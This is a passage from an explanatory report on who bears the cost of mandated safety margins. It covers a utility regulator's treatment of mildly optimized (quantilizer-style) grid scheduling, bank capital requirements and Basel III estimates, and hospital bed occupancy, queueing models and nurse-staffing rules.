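The main limit on recovery is the prudence review, in which a commission asks whether a utility's decision was reasonable given what its managers knew or should have known at the time. If it wasn't, the commission can disallow the cost, and shareholders pay it. In the 1980s, US commissions disallowed billions of dollars that utilities had spent on nuclear plants. Fuel clauses only partly protect utilities from disallowance because many commissions review fuel spending after the utility has collected the money.

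Mild optimization would be awkward to defend in such a review. An opponent could rerun the software and show that the utility knowingly passed over schedules that were about $22,000 a day cheaper. The utility would have to say it was avoiding dangers it couldn't name. If the chance of losing the case is 20%, shareholders' expected loss is $1.6 million a year, with no possible gain to offset it. A utility that optimizes fully can say that it used the industry's standard method, even if its schedule later contributes to a blackout.

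Advance approval would remove most of this risk. The commission could approve the value of q, the base distribution and a yearly limit on the extra cost, and would later review only whether the utility had followed that procedure. The commission would have to be willing to defend its decision, since it could no longer blame the utility for the whole expense.

Performance-based regulation links part of a utility's profit to measured results, such as fuel costs or the length of power cuts. Suppose shareholders keep or pay 10% of any difference between forecast and actual fuel costs. If the forecast assumes full optimization, the mild schedule costs them $0.8 million a year. Raising the forecast to $408 million removes this penalty, but shareholders would still gain $0.8 million by secretly returning to full optimization. A bonus for fewer power cuts would help only if the hidden dangers occurred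 often enough to affect the power-cut statistics.

Research summarised by Fabrizio and colleagues suggests that the type of incentive matters. Knittel studied US plants up to 1996 and found that programmes aimed at fuel costs or plant performance were associated with efficiency gains of about 1% to 2%. Price caps, rate freezes and other broad reforms generally had insignificant or negative effects. Caps may therefore put less pressure on mild optimization than simple arithmetic implies, perhaps because utilities expect the regulator to take back any savings at the next review. A programme aimed at fuel costs is a greater threat because the efficiency loss appears in those costs.

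### Rate freezes and elections

Commissions have recently had less political freedom to approve new costs. In July 2025, after a series of increases, Georgia's commission agreed to freeze Georgia Power's base rates through 2028, excluding fuel and storm costs. Voters still replaced two of the five commissioners that November. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill was elected governor in 2025 after promising to freeze electricity rates, and she signed orders aimed at holding down bills on her first day in office, in January 2026.

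A rate freeze turns rate-of-return regulation into something like a price cap. If the freeze covers only base rates, as in Georgia, the utility can still charge customers for a mild schedule's extra fuel through the fuel clause, but shareholders pay for the software and its auditors until the freeze ends. If it covers the whole bill, shareholders pay for both and have a reason to switch back to full optimization.

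The extra $8 is less than 1% of the household's yearly bill, so it is unlikely to decide an election on its own. But a commission could easily promise to remove it, because the utility would only have to change one setting. Cancelling a coal contract or closing a half-built plant takes longer and usually costs money.

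## Cost estimates and natural experiments for bank capital requirements

Banks compete for borrowers much as carriers compete for shippers, and no commission sets their prices to cover their costs. Yet regulators in most countries require all of them to maintain the same kind of safety margin, called capital. Economists have argued for decades about what this margin costs and who bears that cost. The capital requirement is probably the best-documented case of a uniform mandate that makes competing firms absorb the cost of safety.

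### Equity and risk weights

A bank funds its loans with debt, including customers' deposits, and with equity, which belongs to its shareholders. Bank capital is mostly equity. A capital requirement limits how much of its lending the bank can fund with debt. It doesn't require the bank to set cash aside. When loans go bad, shareholders bear the loss first, and the bank stays solvent until their equity runs out.

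Most requirements compare equity with risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank has $20 billion of government bonds with a weight of 0%, $40 billion of mortgages at 50% and $40 billion of business loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are

0 + $20 billion + $40 billion = $60 billion.

With $6 billion of equity, its capital ratio is 10%. Its leverage ratio, which is equity divided by all $100 billion of assets regardless of their risk, is 6%.

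*Setting Bank Capital Requirements* (Money and Banking, 2020) explains that capital works as self-insurance and gives managers a reason to be careful. But a bank left to itself would hold less capital than the public wants. When a large bank fails, other banks, borrowers and taxpayers lose money too, while shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Depositors with government insurance don't ask a risky bank for higher interest. Tax law also favours debt, because a bank can usually deduct interest, but not dividends, from its taxable profit. Admati (2024), a Stanford economist, called this subsidy unjustifiable in a letter to US regulators.

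### Six basis points, or three

Suppose a bank raises its equity from 10% to 11% of its total assets, its shareholders require a return of 10%, and its debt costs 4%. Its average cost of funding goes from

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.60%

to

0.11 × 10% + 0.89 × 4% = 4.66%.

The increase is 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points). A borrower with a $300,000 mortgage would pay $180 more a year if the bank passed on the whole cost.

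This calculation assumes that shareholders still want 10%, although their shares have become safer. In 1958, the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that without taxes or bankruptcy costs, a firm's value doesn't depend on how it divides its funding between debt and equity. The bank's loans earn the same income with the same risk as before, and more equity spreads that risk more thinly. If r_A is the return on the bank's assets, r_D the cost of its debt, and D/E the ratio of debt to equity, shareholders require

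r_E = r_A + (r_A − r_D) × D/E.

With 11% equity, the required return on equity is 4.60% + 0.60% × 0.89/0.11, or about 9.45%. The saving from paying a lower return on each dollar of equity exactly offsets the cost of using more equity.

| Share of the extra cost offset | Return that shareholders require | Funding cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 4.66% | 6 basis points |
| Half | 9.73% | 4.63% | 3 basis points |
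| All | 9.45% | 4.60% | 0 |

The last row also describes a bank that is alone in raising its equity and can't charge its borrowers more. Its shareholders would earn 9.45%, which is all they would now require if Modigliani and Miller are right.

In *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013) argue that bank equity isn't expensive for society. They write that much of the case against higher requirements either holds the required return on equity fixed or confuses the bank's costs with society's. For example, at a tax rate of 25%, replacing 1% of a bank's funding with equity costs the bank about 1 basis point in lost deductions, but the government collects that money.

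DeAngelo and Stulz defend high bank leverage. Customers accept low interest on deposits because they can withdraw the money at any time, so a bank that replaces deposits with equity gives up a cheap source of funding, which Modigliani and Miller leave out of their argument. In DeAngelo and Stulz's model, limits on leverage also make it harder for regulated banks to compete with unregulated lenders. Stulz discloses that he sits on the board of a bank affected by capital requirements, which is a reason to check the assumptions closely, though customers do value deposits.

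The offset is probably partial. Whatever its exact size, Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano concluded in *Optimal bank capital* that banks should have far more equity than they had in the years before the study, and more than the international rules agreed at the time would require.

### The Basel Committee's estimate

Those rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agree on standards and then write them into national law. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the committee agreed on a stricter set, Basel III. Its 2010 report, *An assessment of the long-term economic impact*, estimates that each extra percentage point of capital, measured against risk-weighted assets, adds 13 basis points to the interest margin on loans and reduces national output by 0.09%.

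The estimate of 13 basis points is based on shareholders continuing to require a return on equity of nearly 15%, the average from 1993 to 2007, and on borrowers paying the whole cost. With a required return of 10%, the estimate falls to 7 basis points. The Committee considers its estimates close to an upper bound. A bank could also cover the cost of the extra percentage point of capital by cutting its operating expenses by 4%, or by accepting a return on equity 2 percentage points lower.

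On the other side of the account are banking crises, which have hit a typical country once every 20 to 25 years. The median estimate of a crisis's total cost is about 60% of one year's output, spread over many years. Lowering the yearly chance of a crisis by 1 percentage point is therefore worth 0.6% of output a year, and an extra point of capital pays for itself if it lowers that chance by

0.09 / 0.6 = 0.15 percentage points,

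for example from 4.5% to 4.35%. If output eventually recovers fully after a crisis, the median cost is only about 20%, and the chance must fall by 0.45 points.

The weakest part of the estimate is how much capital lowers the chance of a banking crisis. In the Committee's models, raising the capital ratio from 7% to 8% lowers that chance three times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%, but the Committee admits that the rate of reduction is very hard to pin down. It also had an interest in the answer, since it was assessing its own proposals. *Basel III* (Angelini, Clerc and colleagues, 2015) found that the costs were considerably below the benefits, but it took the benefits from the Committee's report, so it provides little independent support for the benefit estimate.

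The banking industry expected much greater damage. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, predicted that the reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. Regulators said their own reports refuted such claims, according to American Banker's *Reports Dispute Claims New Basel Standards Will Hurt Economy* (2010). One of those reports covered the years when banks would be adjusting, and it estimated only costs, as G24 (2010) pointed out on behalf of a group of developing countries.

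A later Bank of England paper, *Measuring the macroeconomic costs* (2015), put the best level of capital at 10% to 14% of risk-weighted assets. It assumed that new powers to wind up failing banks would make crises rarer and less costly, which lowered the value of extra equity. As with the reserve margins of power grids, the best level depends much more on the assumed harm from a crisis than on the cost of preventing one.

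### Banks whose requirements changed

Until the financial crisis, UK supervisors set a separate capital requirement for each bank and revised it from time to time. In a 2014 paper, the economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek used these revisions to compare banks whose requirements had risen with others lending at the same time. Banks lent less after an increase. UK branches of foreign banks, which answered to supervisors in their home countries, lent more and replaced about a third of the lost credit.

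Another test came in 2011, when the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by mid-2012. It chose banks by their size within their own country, so it included some banks and left out others of the same size elsewhere. Reint Gropp and colleagues compared the two groups and found that the chosen banks raised their ratios by cutting credit rather than by issuing shares.

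Both studies measure what happens soon after a change, when new equity is hardest to raise, so they probably exaggerate the long-run effect. Still, they show a response that the Committee's model of gradually rising loan prices leaves out. A capital ratio is capital divided by assets, and the banks changed whichever was cheaper to change. A carrier under a mandate to optimize mildly might similarly stop serving its most awkward customers, because slightly worse routes cost the most there.

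### Shrinking the risk weights

A bank can also raise its capital ratio without adding equity or cutting loans, by reporting that its loans are safer. From the mid-2000s, the Basel rules let large banks estimate risk with their own models. Suppose the bank with $6 billion of equity has a model that lowers the risk weight on its business loans from 100% to 60%. Its risk-weighted assets fall from $60 billion to $44 billion, and its capital ratio rises from 10% to 13.6%. The bank could now borrow $1.6 billion, pay it to shareholders and still report 10%, although its equity would have fallen from 6% of its assets to 4.4%.

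Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that moved their loan portfolios to internal models in stages, which let them compare loans that had moved with loans that had not. The models underestimated how many borrowers would default. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans that the models rated as safer, which suggests that they understood the risk better than they reported.

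Risk-weight arbitrage does not depend on flattering estimates. Before the crisis, a US bank could sell mortgages with a weight of 50% and buy highly rated securities backed by similar mortgages with a weight of 20%, which required less than half as much equity for much the same exposure to house prices. As in the example of the six gas plants, a bank that maximizes its return on equity buys most heavily where the rules underestimate risk the most.

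The final part of Basel III sets a floor to limit the damage. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard weights, whatever its models produce. For the bank in the example, the floor is $43.5 billion, so its model's $44 billion would just pass. The Bank of England takes the blunter approach of adding a margin. Its capital benchmark is an optimum of 11% plus 2 percentage points for gaps and flaws in measuring risk-weighted assets, according to NCB Capital Markets' *Bank of England Eases Bank Capital Requirements in Bid to Boost Growth* (2025).

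Banks can't game a leverage ratio this way because it has no risk weights. But it requires as much equity for a government bond as for a risky loan of the same size, so a bank close to its limit has a reason to prefer the loan.

### Lenders outside the rules

Lending can also move out of banks, as freight can move to carriers that escape a mandate. Non-banks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Greg Buchak and colleagues attributed about 60% of the growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to better technology. In the opinion article *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, Wiener (2026) writes that banks themselves pulled back from mortgages, and expects lower capital requirements to bring them back.

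When lending moves from banks to non-banks, capital requirements look cheaper because borrowers still get their loans. The Basel Committee lists non-bank lending among the reasons its cost estimate may be too high. But the risk moves with the loans, so some of the benefit of the requirements may be lost too.

### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

US regulators proposed in 2023 to complete Basel III by raising large banks' capital requirements by 16%, then lowered the increase to 9% for the biggest banks in a 2024 draft, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 they proposed a cut that, together with changes to stress tests, would reduce requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the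 board*. The reduction for the largest banks would be about $42.1 billion (Mondaq, *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*).

The Basel part alone would raise capital requirements by 1.4% on average for some banks, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). It would also replace the two current calculations, one of which uses internal models, with a single calculation based on standard methods. The reductions come from other parts of the package, including a smaller surcharge for the banks whose failure would do the most harm. Capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

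Parts of this were in place by December 2026. Regulators had relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks, replacing a fixed buffer with one that depends on each bank's systemic importance. On 30 September the Federal Reserve finalized changes to its stress tests, and it will average the last two years' results when it sets a bank's buffer (Diario Libre's *La Fed aprueba cambios en sus tests de estrés bancario* (2026)). The Basel rules themselves were still pending on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026)).

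Banks were still asking for more concessions, including on credit lines they can cancel at any time, such as those on credit cards. These lines currently need no capital, but the draft would count 10% of the unused amount. Regulators replied that banks might not cancel them in a crisis (Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026)).

In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for Tier 1 capital (equity plus some similar instruments) from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, citing better measurement of risk among its reasons, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FPC assessment of bank capital requirements* (2025). On 26 November 2026 it announced further cuts of 0.3 percentage points on average for major banks and 0.6 for the largest UK-focused lenders. A lower leverage requirement and other changes bring the total to 0.5 points, though regulators have yet to consult on parts of it (The Standard's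 *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*). The finance minister and the banks' lobby had pressed for bolder cuts, but the Bank warned that going further could threaten financial stability, according to Al Bayan's *بنك إنجلترا يخفض متطلبات رأس المال للمصارف*. The UK scheduled its final Basel III rules for 1 January 2027, according to *BoE lowers capital benchmark for first time in a decade*.

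The European Union has applied most of the final package since January 2025 and is phasing in the floor on internal models over several years. It has twice postponed the part on trading risk, most recently to January 2027, partly because it didn't want its banks to face stricter rules than their US competitors.

### From capital ratios to search limits

Capital is an unusually broad safety margin. Spare power at the six gas plants is lost if the pipeline fails, but a dollar of equity absorbs a dollar of loss from any cause. Capital therefore gives some of the protection against unforeseen dangers that a quantilizer is meant to give. Its weak point is the risk weights, because they depend on dangers that someone has already identified.

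An examiner can calculate a bank's leverage ratio from its audited accounts in minutes, but no accounts record how hard a program searched. The nearest equivalent to a leverage ratio would be a single value of q for every decision, regardless of how risky the operator believes the decision is. This would waste money on harmless decisions, but an operator couldn't loosen the requirement by reporting that a decision was safe.

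Capital rules were also easier to defend because they could be measured. Everyone in the British argument could see that the proposed cut was half a percentage point, and the Bank of England could say where it would stop cutting. Limits on search have no such public number, and countries have no body like the Basel Committee through which to agree on them. The delays over trading risk suggest that even an established body can't stop its members from waiting for each other.

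Part of what a bank loses by using more equity is a tax advantage, which the public gets back, but nobody recovers the cost of the extra gas that plants burn when a grid operator runs a worse schedule. Shareholders in a safer carrier, like those in a safer bank, might accept a lower return, but they would have to accept a profit of 1.06 instead of 3 to offset the whole loss in the earlier example.

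UK supervisors can also release one capital buffer, currently 2% of risk-weighted assets, so that banks can keep lending in a downturn. A regulator could likewise let a grid operator search harder during an emergency, when power is scarce. But that would lift the limit on search during the coldest night of the year, when the pipeline is most likely to fail.

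## Queueing models and outcome studies of spare hospital capacity

A hospital's equivalent of bank capital is empty beds and enough nurses to care for new patients. Queueing theory predicts how much longer patients wait when this margin shrinks, and researchers have tried to measure whether more of them die.

### Waiting times in small and large units

Patients arrive at random and stay for unpredictable lengths of time, and a hospital can't save unused bed-days for when it is busy. It therefore needs empty beds on most days to have enough on the busiest ones.

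The Danish mathematician Agner Erlang developed the first queueing models for telephone exchanges about a century ago. In the version called Erlang C, patients who find every bed full wait in a single queue. Suppose a unit has c beds and needs a of them on average, where a is the number of arrivals per day multiplied by the average stay in days. Its occupancy is ρ = a/c, and the chance that a new patient has to wait is

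P(wait) = X / (S + X),

where X = (a^c / c!) / (1 − ρ), and S is the sum of a^k / k! for every k from 0 to c − 1. The patients who do wait have an average wait of

average stay / [c(1 − ρ)].

The bottom of this fraction is the average number of empty beds. Halving that number doubles the wait, which is why waits rise steeply as occupancy nears 100%. The table gives the results for an average stay of five days.

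| Unit | Empty beds on average | Chance of waiting | Average wait of those who wait | Average wait of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 beds, 85% occupied | 1.5 | 53% | 80 hours | 42 hours |
| 10 beds, 95% occupied | 0.5 | 83% | 240 hours | 198 hours |
| 100 beds, 85% occupied | 15 | 7.5% | 8 hours | 36 minutes |
| 100 beds, 95% occupied | 5 | 51% | 24 hours | 12 hours |

The large unit copes much better because variations in demand partly cancel out across many patients. At 95% occupancy, its patients are about as likely to wait as the small unit's patients are at 85%.

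The model assumes that arrivals are independent and have the same average rate all year, that lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution, that any bed suits any patient, and that nobody leaves the queue. No hospital would let patients wait ten days for a bed on a small ward. Staff would send somebody home early or put the new patient on the wrong ward, and the resulting harm would not appear in the waiting time.

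### The 85% target

Many hospitals aim for an average occupancy of 85%, a figure usually traced to Bagust, Place and Posnett's *Dynamics of bed use in accommodating emergency admissions* (1999). The paper simulated the daily flow of emergency patients through an acute hospital and counted the days on which it ran out of beds. Risks became noticeable above about 85%, and at 90% or more the hospital could expect regular shortages and periodic crises. At 85%, it would be short of beds on four days a year, according to the summary in *Hospital bed occupancy*. The UK's National Audit Office cited the simulation in a February 2000 report, as LSE recounts, and the figure became more widely used after that.

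Bagust and colleagues had modelled a single pool of 200 medical beds. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* checked their result with a related formula, Erlang B, in which patients who find no bed go elsewhere. For 200 beds, it gives a turn-away rate of about 0.1% at 83% occupancy, 1% at 90% and 3% at 93%. The formula therefore supports the simulation's result for a single pool, but the result does not hold for a whole hospital divided into wards.

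Proudlove (2024), in *The 85% bed occupancy fallacy*, describes a children's unit in Greater Manchester with 34 beds and 54% occupancy. In a simple model, the chance that every bed is full is 0.1%. Cutting the unit to 22 beds would raise occupancy to the recommended 85% and the chance of being full to 34%. Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, fitted a simulation to lengths of stay from all of England. Their targets range from 45% to 79% for a 15-bed ward and from 64% to 84% for a 50-bed ward, so 85% is too high for nearly all of these wards.

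Bain, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*, object to treating occupancy as a target because it results from how many patients arrive, how long they stay and how many beds there are. They prefer comparing the cost of turning a patient away with the cost of keeping a bed empty, much as a grid planner compares the value of lost load with the cost of a spare plant. Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare still recommends occupancy of 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*.

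*Dimensioning hospital wards using the Erlang loss model* (de Bruin, Bekker and colleagues, 2009) points out that most hospitals apply the same occupancy target to wards of every size, which is hardest on the small ones. A single number is easy to remember and enforce, but using one value of q for every decision in a hospital would have the same flaw.

### Lean management and tighter schedules

Lean management, which began in car factories, is the practice of finding and removing time and stock that add nothing for the customer. In a hospital, that might mean doing a scan on the day a doctor orders it, or arranging a patient's transport home before the morning of discharge.

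Proudlove uses a standard approximation to show where the gains come from. For a single bed,

average wait ≈ V × U × T,

where T is the average stay, U is ρ/(1 − ρ), and V measures how irregular arrivals and stays are. U is 5.7 at 85% occupancy and 19 at 95%. V is half the sum of two squares, one for arrivals and one for stays, and equals 1 when both are as irregular as Erlang C assumes. If the hospital spaces its planned admissions more evenly and halves the irregularity of arrivals, V falls to (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. Waits fall by more than a third without an extra bed.

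Shorter stays also free up beds. Suppose the 100-bed unit at 85% occupancy cuts its average stay from 5 days to 4.5. It now has 23.5 empty beds on average, and patients who have to wait do so for under 5 hours instead of 8. But if the manager then closes 15 beds because they look idle, occupancy rises to 90% and the wait to nearly 13 hours, longer than before stays were shortened. Similarly, managers interviewed for *Solutions for improved hospital-wide patient flows* said that when they added beds and staff, the new capacity filled up quickly and occupancy went back to its old level.

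Optimized schedules remove slack in operating theatres too. Suppose a theatre is open for eight hours, and the length of a day's list varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of one hour. If an optimizer fills all eight hours, the list will overrun on about half the days, and either staff will stay late or the last patient will go home without an operation. Planning seven hours reduces the chance of overrunning to about 16%, but an eighth of the theatre's time then looks wasted in the forecast. A roster with just enough nurses for an average day has the same weakness, since about half of all days are busier than average.

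Hospitals also take a risk when they plan around savings they haven't yet made. *Development and application of simulation modelling for orthopaedic elective resource planning* modelled a proposed unit for planned bone and joint surgery in England. The unit could do more operations with the proposed beds if patients' stays fell to national benchmarks, but it wouldn't have enough beds if stays didn't change.

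### Occupancy, strain and deaths

Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022), in *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, studied English public hospitals from 2010 to 2018. Occupancy 5 percentage points higher was associated with 1.1% more deaths overall and 3.1% more deaths after surgery. They found no link between occupancy and deaths from heart attack, hip fracture or stroke, or between occupancy and emergency readmissions.

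They don't interpret these figures as causal. Except for surgical deaths, the pattern came from differences between hospitals that persisted for years, so fuller hospitals may simply have had worse management, or patients who were frailer in ways the adjustments missed. Earlier studies from Germany, Denmark and Western Australia linked high occupancy with more deaths, but one from the United States found fewer deaths on fuller wards.

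Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, tried to get closer to a causal estimate, using 1,152,506 cases from 102 Swiss hospitals. They called a day busy if it was among that hospital's busiest 15% of the year, and gave more weight to patients whose exposure to busy days was unusual for their circumstances. Each extra busy day raised the odds of dying within 14 days by 2%. Five busy days would raise them by about 10%, or roughly 15 more deaths per 10,000 patients at the average death rate of 1.5%.

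The Swiss data didn't include staffing, so busy days might be dangerous only because there were too few nurses, in which case more beds alone wouldn't help. The study also doesn't establish a safe occupancy level, because its cut-off ranged from 42% in one hospital to 96% in another. An earlier German study of 83 hospitals found a tipping point at 92.5%, but Sharma and colleagues doubt that one threshold fits hospitals of different kinds.

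The pandemic put far greater strain on hospitals. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) describes how many planned procedures stopped. Some US hospitals also adopted crisis standards that put the immediate needs of large groups above the best outcome for each patient. *COVID-19 Admission Rates and Changes in Care Quality in US Hospitals* reports that many studies found higher death rates among COVID-19 patients under strain, and fewer found them among other patients. It also reports that the mix of patients changed during surges, which makes death rates difficult to compare.

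*Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* compared busier and quieter months at 146 hospitals in Ontario and 89 in Alberta. Deaths among COVID-19 patients rose with the surge, with an odds ratio of 1.80. For patients with five other conditions, neither deaths nor lengths of stay changed significantly. The hospitals may have protected these patients by postponing other work, a form of surge capacity that requires little spending in advance. The burden fell on the people whose operations were postponed, and a study of hospitalized patients cannot measure what happened to them.

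The link between strain and deaths is probably real in very full hospitals, but the evidence is too weak to estimate reliably how many lives one empty bed saves.

### Nurse ratios as a mandated loss

A minimum nurse-to-patient ratio makes a hospital pay for nurses it might leave out of an optimized roster. If a ward with 30 patients moves from six patients per nurse to five, it needs six nurses on each shift instead of five, or 20% more.

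Two English studies suggest that the extra nurses might reduce deaths. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* followed 138,133 patients and found that the risk of death rose by 3% for each day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covered 626,313 admissions at four hospital groups and found an 8% rise for each such day in a patient's first five days. Both studies adjust for how ill the patients were, but perhaps not fully. The first also found more deaths when there were unusually many nursing assistants, who are unlikely to be the cause. Wards may call in assistants when their patients need more care.

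In 1999 California passed the first US law setting nurse-to-patient ratios for all acute hospitals, and since 2005 a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward may have at most five patients. The economists Andrew Cook, Martin Gaynor and colleagues compared hospitals that had to hire more nurses with others that already complied. Staffing improved, but the patient safety measures they examined did not improve relative to the other hospitals. The law therefore spread the cost of extra staffing across competing hospitals, but its benefit remained uncertain.

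The results from Queensland, Australia, are much more favourable. The state set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 outside the policy, using records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though that rise could have been chance. Readmissions rose only in the comparison hospitals, and length of stay fell by about 5% more in the hospitals with ratios.

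India Medtoday's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that the ratios required about 167 extra staff, at a cost of A$33 million over two years. It estimates that they avoided 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days in hospital. The cost per death avoided was about A$228,000 before counting any savings. McHugh and colleagues estimate that the savings were more than twice the cost of the staff.

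There are reasons to be cautious about both results. The state chose the hospitals, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the trend. McHugh and colleagues also estimate that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds of death by 7%. At that rate, nurses would have needed about 1.6 fewer patients each to explain the whole 11% fall, so something else may have contributed. The 29,222 days over two years equal about 40 beds in total across 27 hospitals. A hospital doesn't save the full cost of a bed by emptying it now and then. It can close the bed to save money or keep it staffed and empty as a safety margin, but it can't get both benefits from the same bed.

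### The US nursing-home rule

In May 2024, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid set a national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day in nursing homes. At least 0.55 hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides, and a registered nurse had to be on site at all times. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of care a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts.

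According to CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down the staffing rule's main provisions in 2025, the Texas court because it found that the agency had exceeded its authority. On 4 July 2025, Congress barred the agency from enforcing the minimums until 30 September 2034. The agency then repealed them, with effect from 2 February 2026, and went back to requiring a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) applauded the repeal and noted that homes must still assess their own staffing needs.

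CMS argues that homes in rural and tribal areas couldn't find enough nurses and might have closed. That is a serious objection to a uniform mandate, which can spread a cost among competitors without creating any more workers. Money was also a problem, because Medicaid pays for most nursing-home residents at rates that the states set, and the rule did not raise those rates. Queensland's ratios applied to hospitals that the state funded and had chosen itself, whereas the US rule required thousands of mostly private homes to find the money first. Congress suspended the US rule within 14 months, before the minimums had been enforced.

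### Who pays for an empty bed

Many health systems pay hospitals a fixed amount for each case, set according to the diagnosis and treatment. England has done so since 2003. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, and each costs $1,000 a day to staff and maintain, occupied or not. The hospital admits 17 patients a day, who stay an average of five days. It spends another $2,000 on treating each patient and receives $7,500 per case.

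| | 100 beds | 90 beds |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 85% | 94% |
| Income per day | $127,500 | $127,500 |
| Cost per day | $134,000 | $124,000 |
| Result per day | −$6,500 | +$3,500 |
| Average wait of those who wait | 8 hours | 24 hours |

The ten extra beds cost $3.65 million a year and bring in no revenue, because the payer pays for treatments but not for keeping spare beds available. Keeping them could therefore bankrupt the hospital even if there were no other hospital within 200 kilometres.

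The payer can correct this if it sets the price from hospitals' average costs. When one of 50 equal hospitals adds ten beds, its cost per case rises by $588, but the average rises by only $12. When all 50 add ten beds, the price eventually rises by the full $588. A uniform mandate therefore works better under fixed prices, as it does in a competitive freight market, although each hospital has to stay solvent until the payer updates the price.

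Under a global budget, the hospital receives a yearly sum regardless of how many patients it treats, so it can keep empty beds without losing income. But it could spend the money for those beds on other things, and a new scanner or a shorter waiting list is easier to defend. The hospital in the example needs $48.9 million a year. If the government cuts that by 2% and the hospital takes the whole cut from its spare capacity, it loses nearly three of its 15 spare beds.

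Public ownership removes the risk of bankruptcy but not this pressure. England's National Health Service (NHS) gets most of its money from general taxation. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani report that annual growth in health spending per person fell from 10% in the 2000s to 1% between 2010 and 2012, and that overnight acute beds fell from 110,568 to 102,194 over the decade. Better surgery and shorter stays explain part of the decline, but occupancy also rose, from 87.7% in late 2010 to 92% in late 2019, according to *A compartmental model to describe acute medical in-patient flow through a hospital*. The NHS's recommended maximum was 92%. RCEM's *Acute Insight Series Beds* (2022), from the UK's college of emergency doctors, links the loss of beds to long waits for admission, delayed ambulances and cancelled operations.

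Even a public body with spare beds may struggle to keep them. Norway set up more than 200 municipal units to keep less seriously ill patients out of hospital, and critics said the units were too empty. Kakad, Utley and Dahl (2023), in *Using stochastic simulation modelling to study occupancy levels*, found that the units turned few patients away and that merging them could reduce the number of beds needed by up to 20%. The saving may well be sensible, but patients would travel further, and the merged units would have less room for an unexpected surge.

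A capacity grant pays a hospital to keep beds and staff available, as a grid's capacity market pays power plants to be available. Bagust and colleagues recommended something similar, arguing that whoever buys hospital care should pay for spare beds as part of an emergency service. In the example, a grant of $10,000 a day would cover the ten beds. The payer would have to check that nurses were available for the beds and that the hospital didn't use them for profitable planned operations. The equivalent for mild optimization would be a payment for the measured difference between the mild schedule and the fully optimized one.

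### When a worse schedule delays patients

A slightly worse schedule makes a grid operator burn more fuel, but in a hospital it may leave sick people waiting. Part of a hospital's efficiency loss can therefore be the kind of harm that mild optimization is supposed to prevent.

Suppose mild scheduling keeps patients in bed 1% longer because scans and discharges happen slightly later than they could. In the 100-bed unit at 85% occupancy, the average wait among patients who have to wait rises from 8 hours to 8.6. At 95% occupancy, it rises from 24 hours to 30, and more patients have to wait in the first place. If the link between occupancy and deaths in England were causal, which it may not be, the change would add about two deaths for every 1,000 that already occur. Mild optimization would have to prevent at least that many deaths to be worthwhile on safety grounds.

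Full optimization can also cause delays. Searching for the schedule with the most operations will favour patients whose stays have been underestimated. Suppose the hospital admits 19 patients a day to the 100-bed unit, expecting them to stay 5 days, but they stay 5.2. The unit then needs 98.8 beds on average, and patients who have to wait for a bed wait more than four days instead of one. A milder schedule that avoided most of this error could shorten waits. A hospital should therefore compare predicted and actual stays before it limits the search, whether it uses a human planner or an AI scheduling tool.

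Letting a random draw decide whether someone with sepsis gets a bed tonight would be reckless. The specification could guarantee urgent patients the first suitable bed and use the draw only for staff rosters or for planned operations of similar urgency. That would reduce the danger but not remove it, because people waiting for planned surgery can also deteriorate.

A very full hospital would probably do better to add beds before it weakens its search. With five more beds, patients in the unit that was 95% full would wait about 13 hours instead of 30 under the same mild schedule.

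## Case histories and surveys of lean and resilient supply chains

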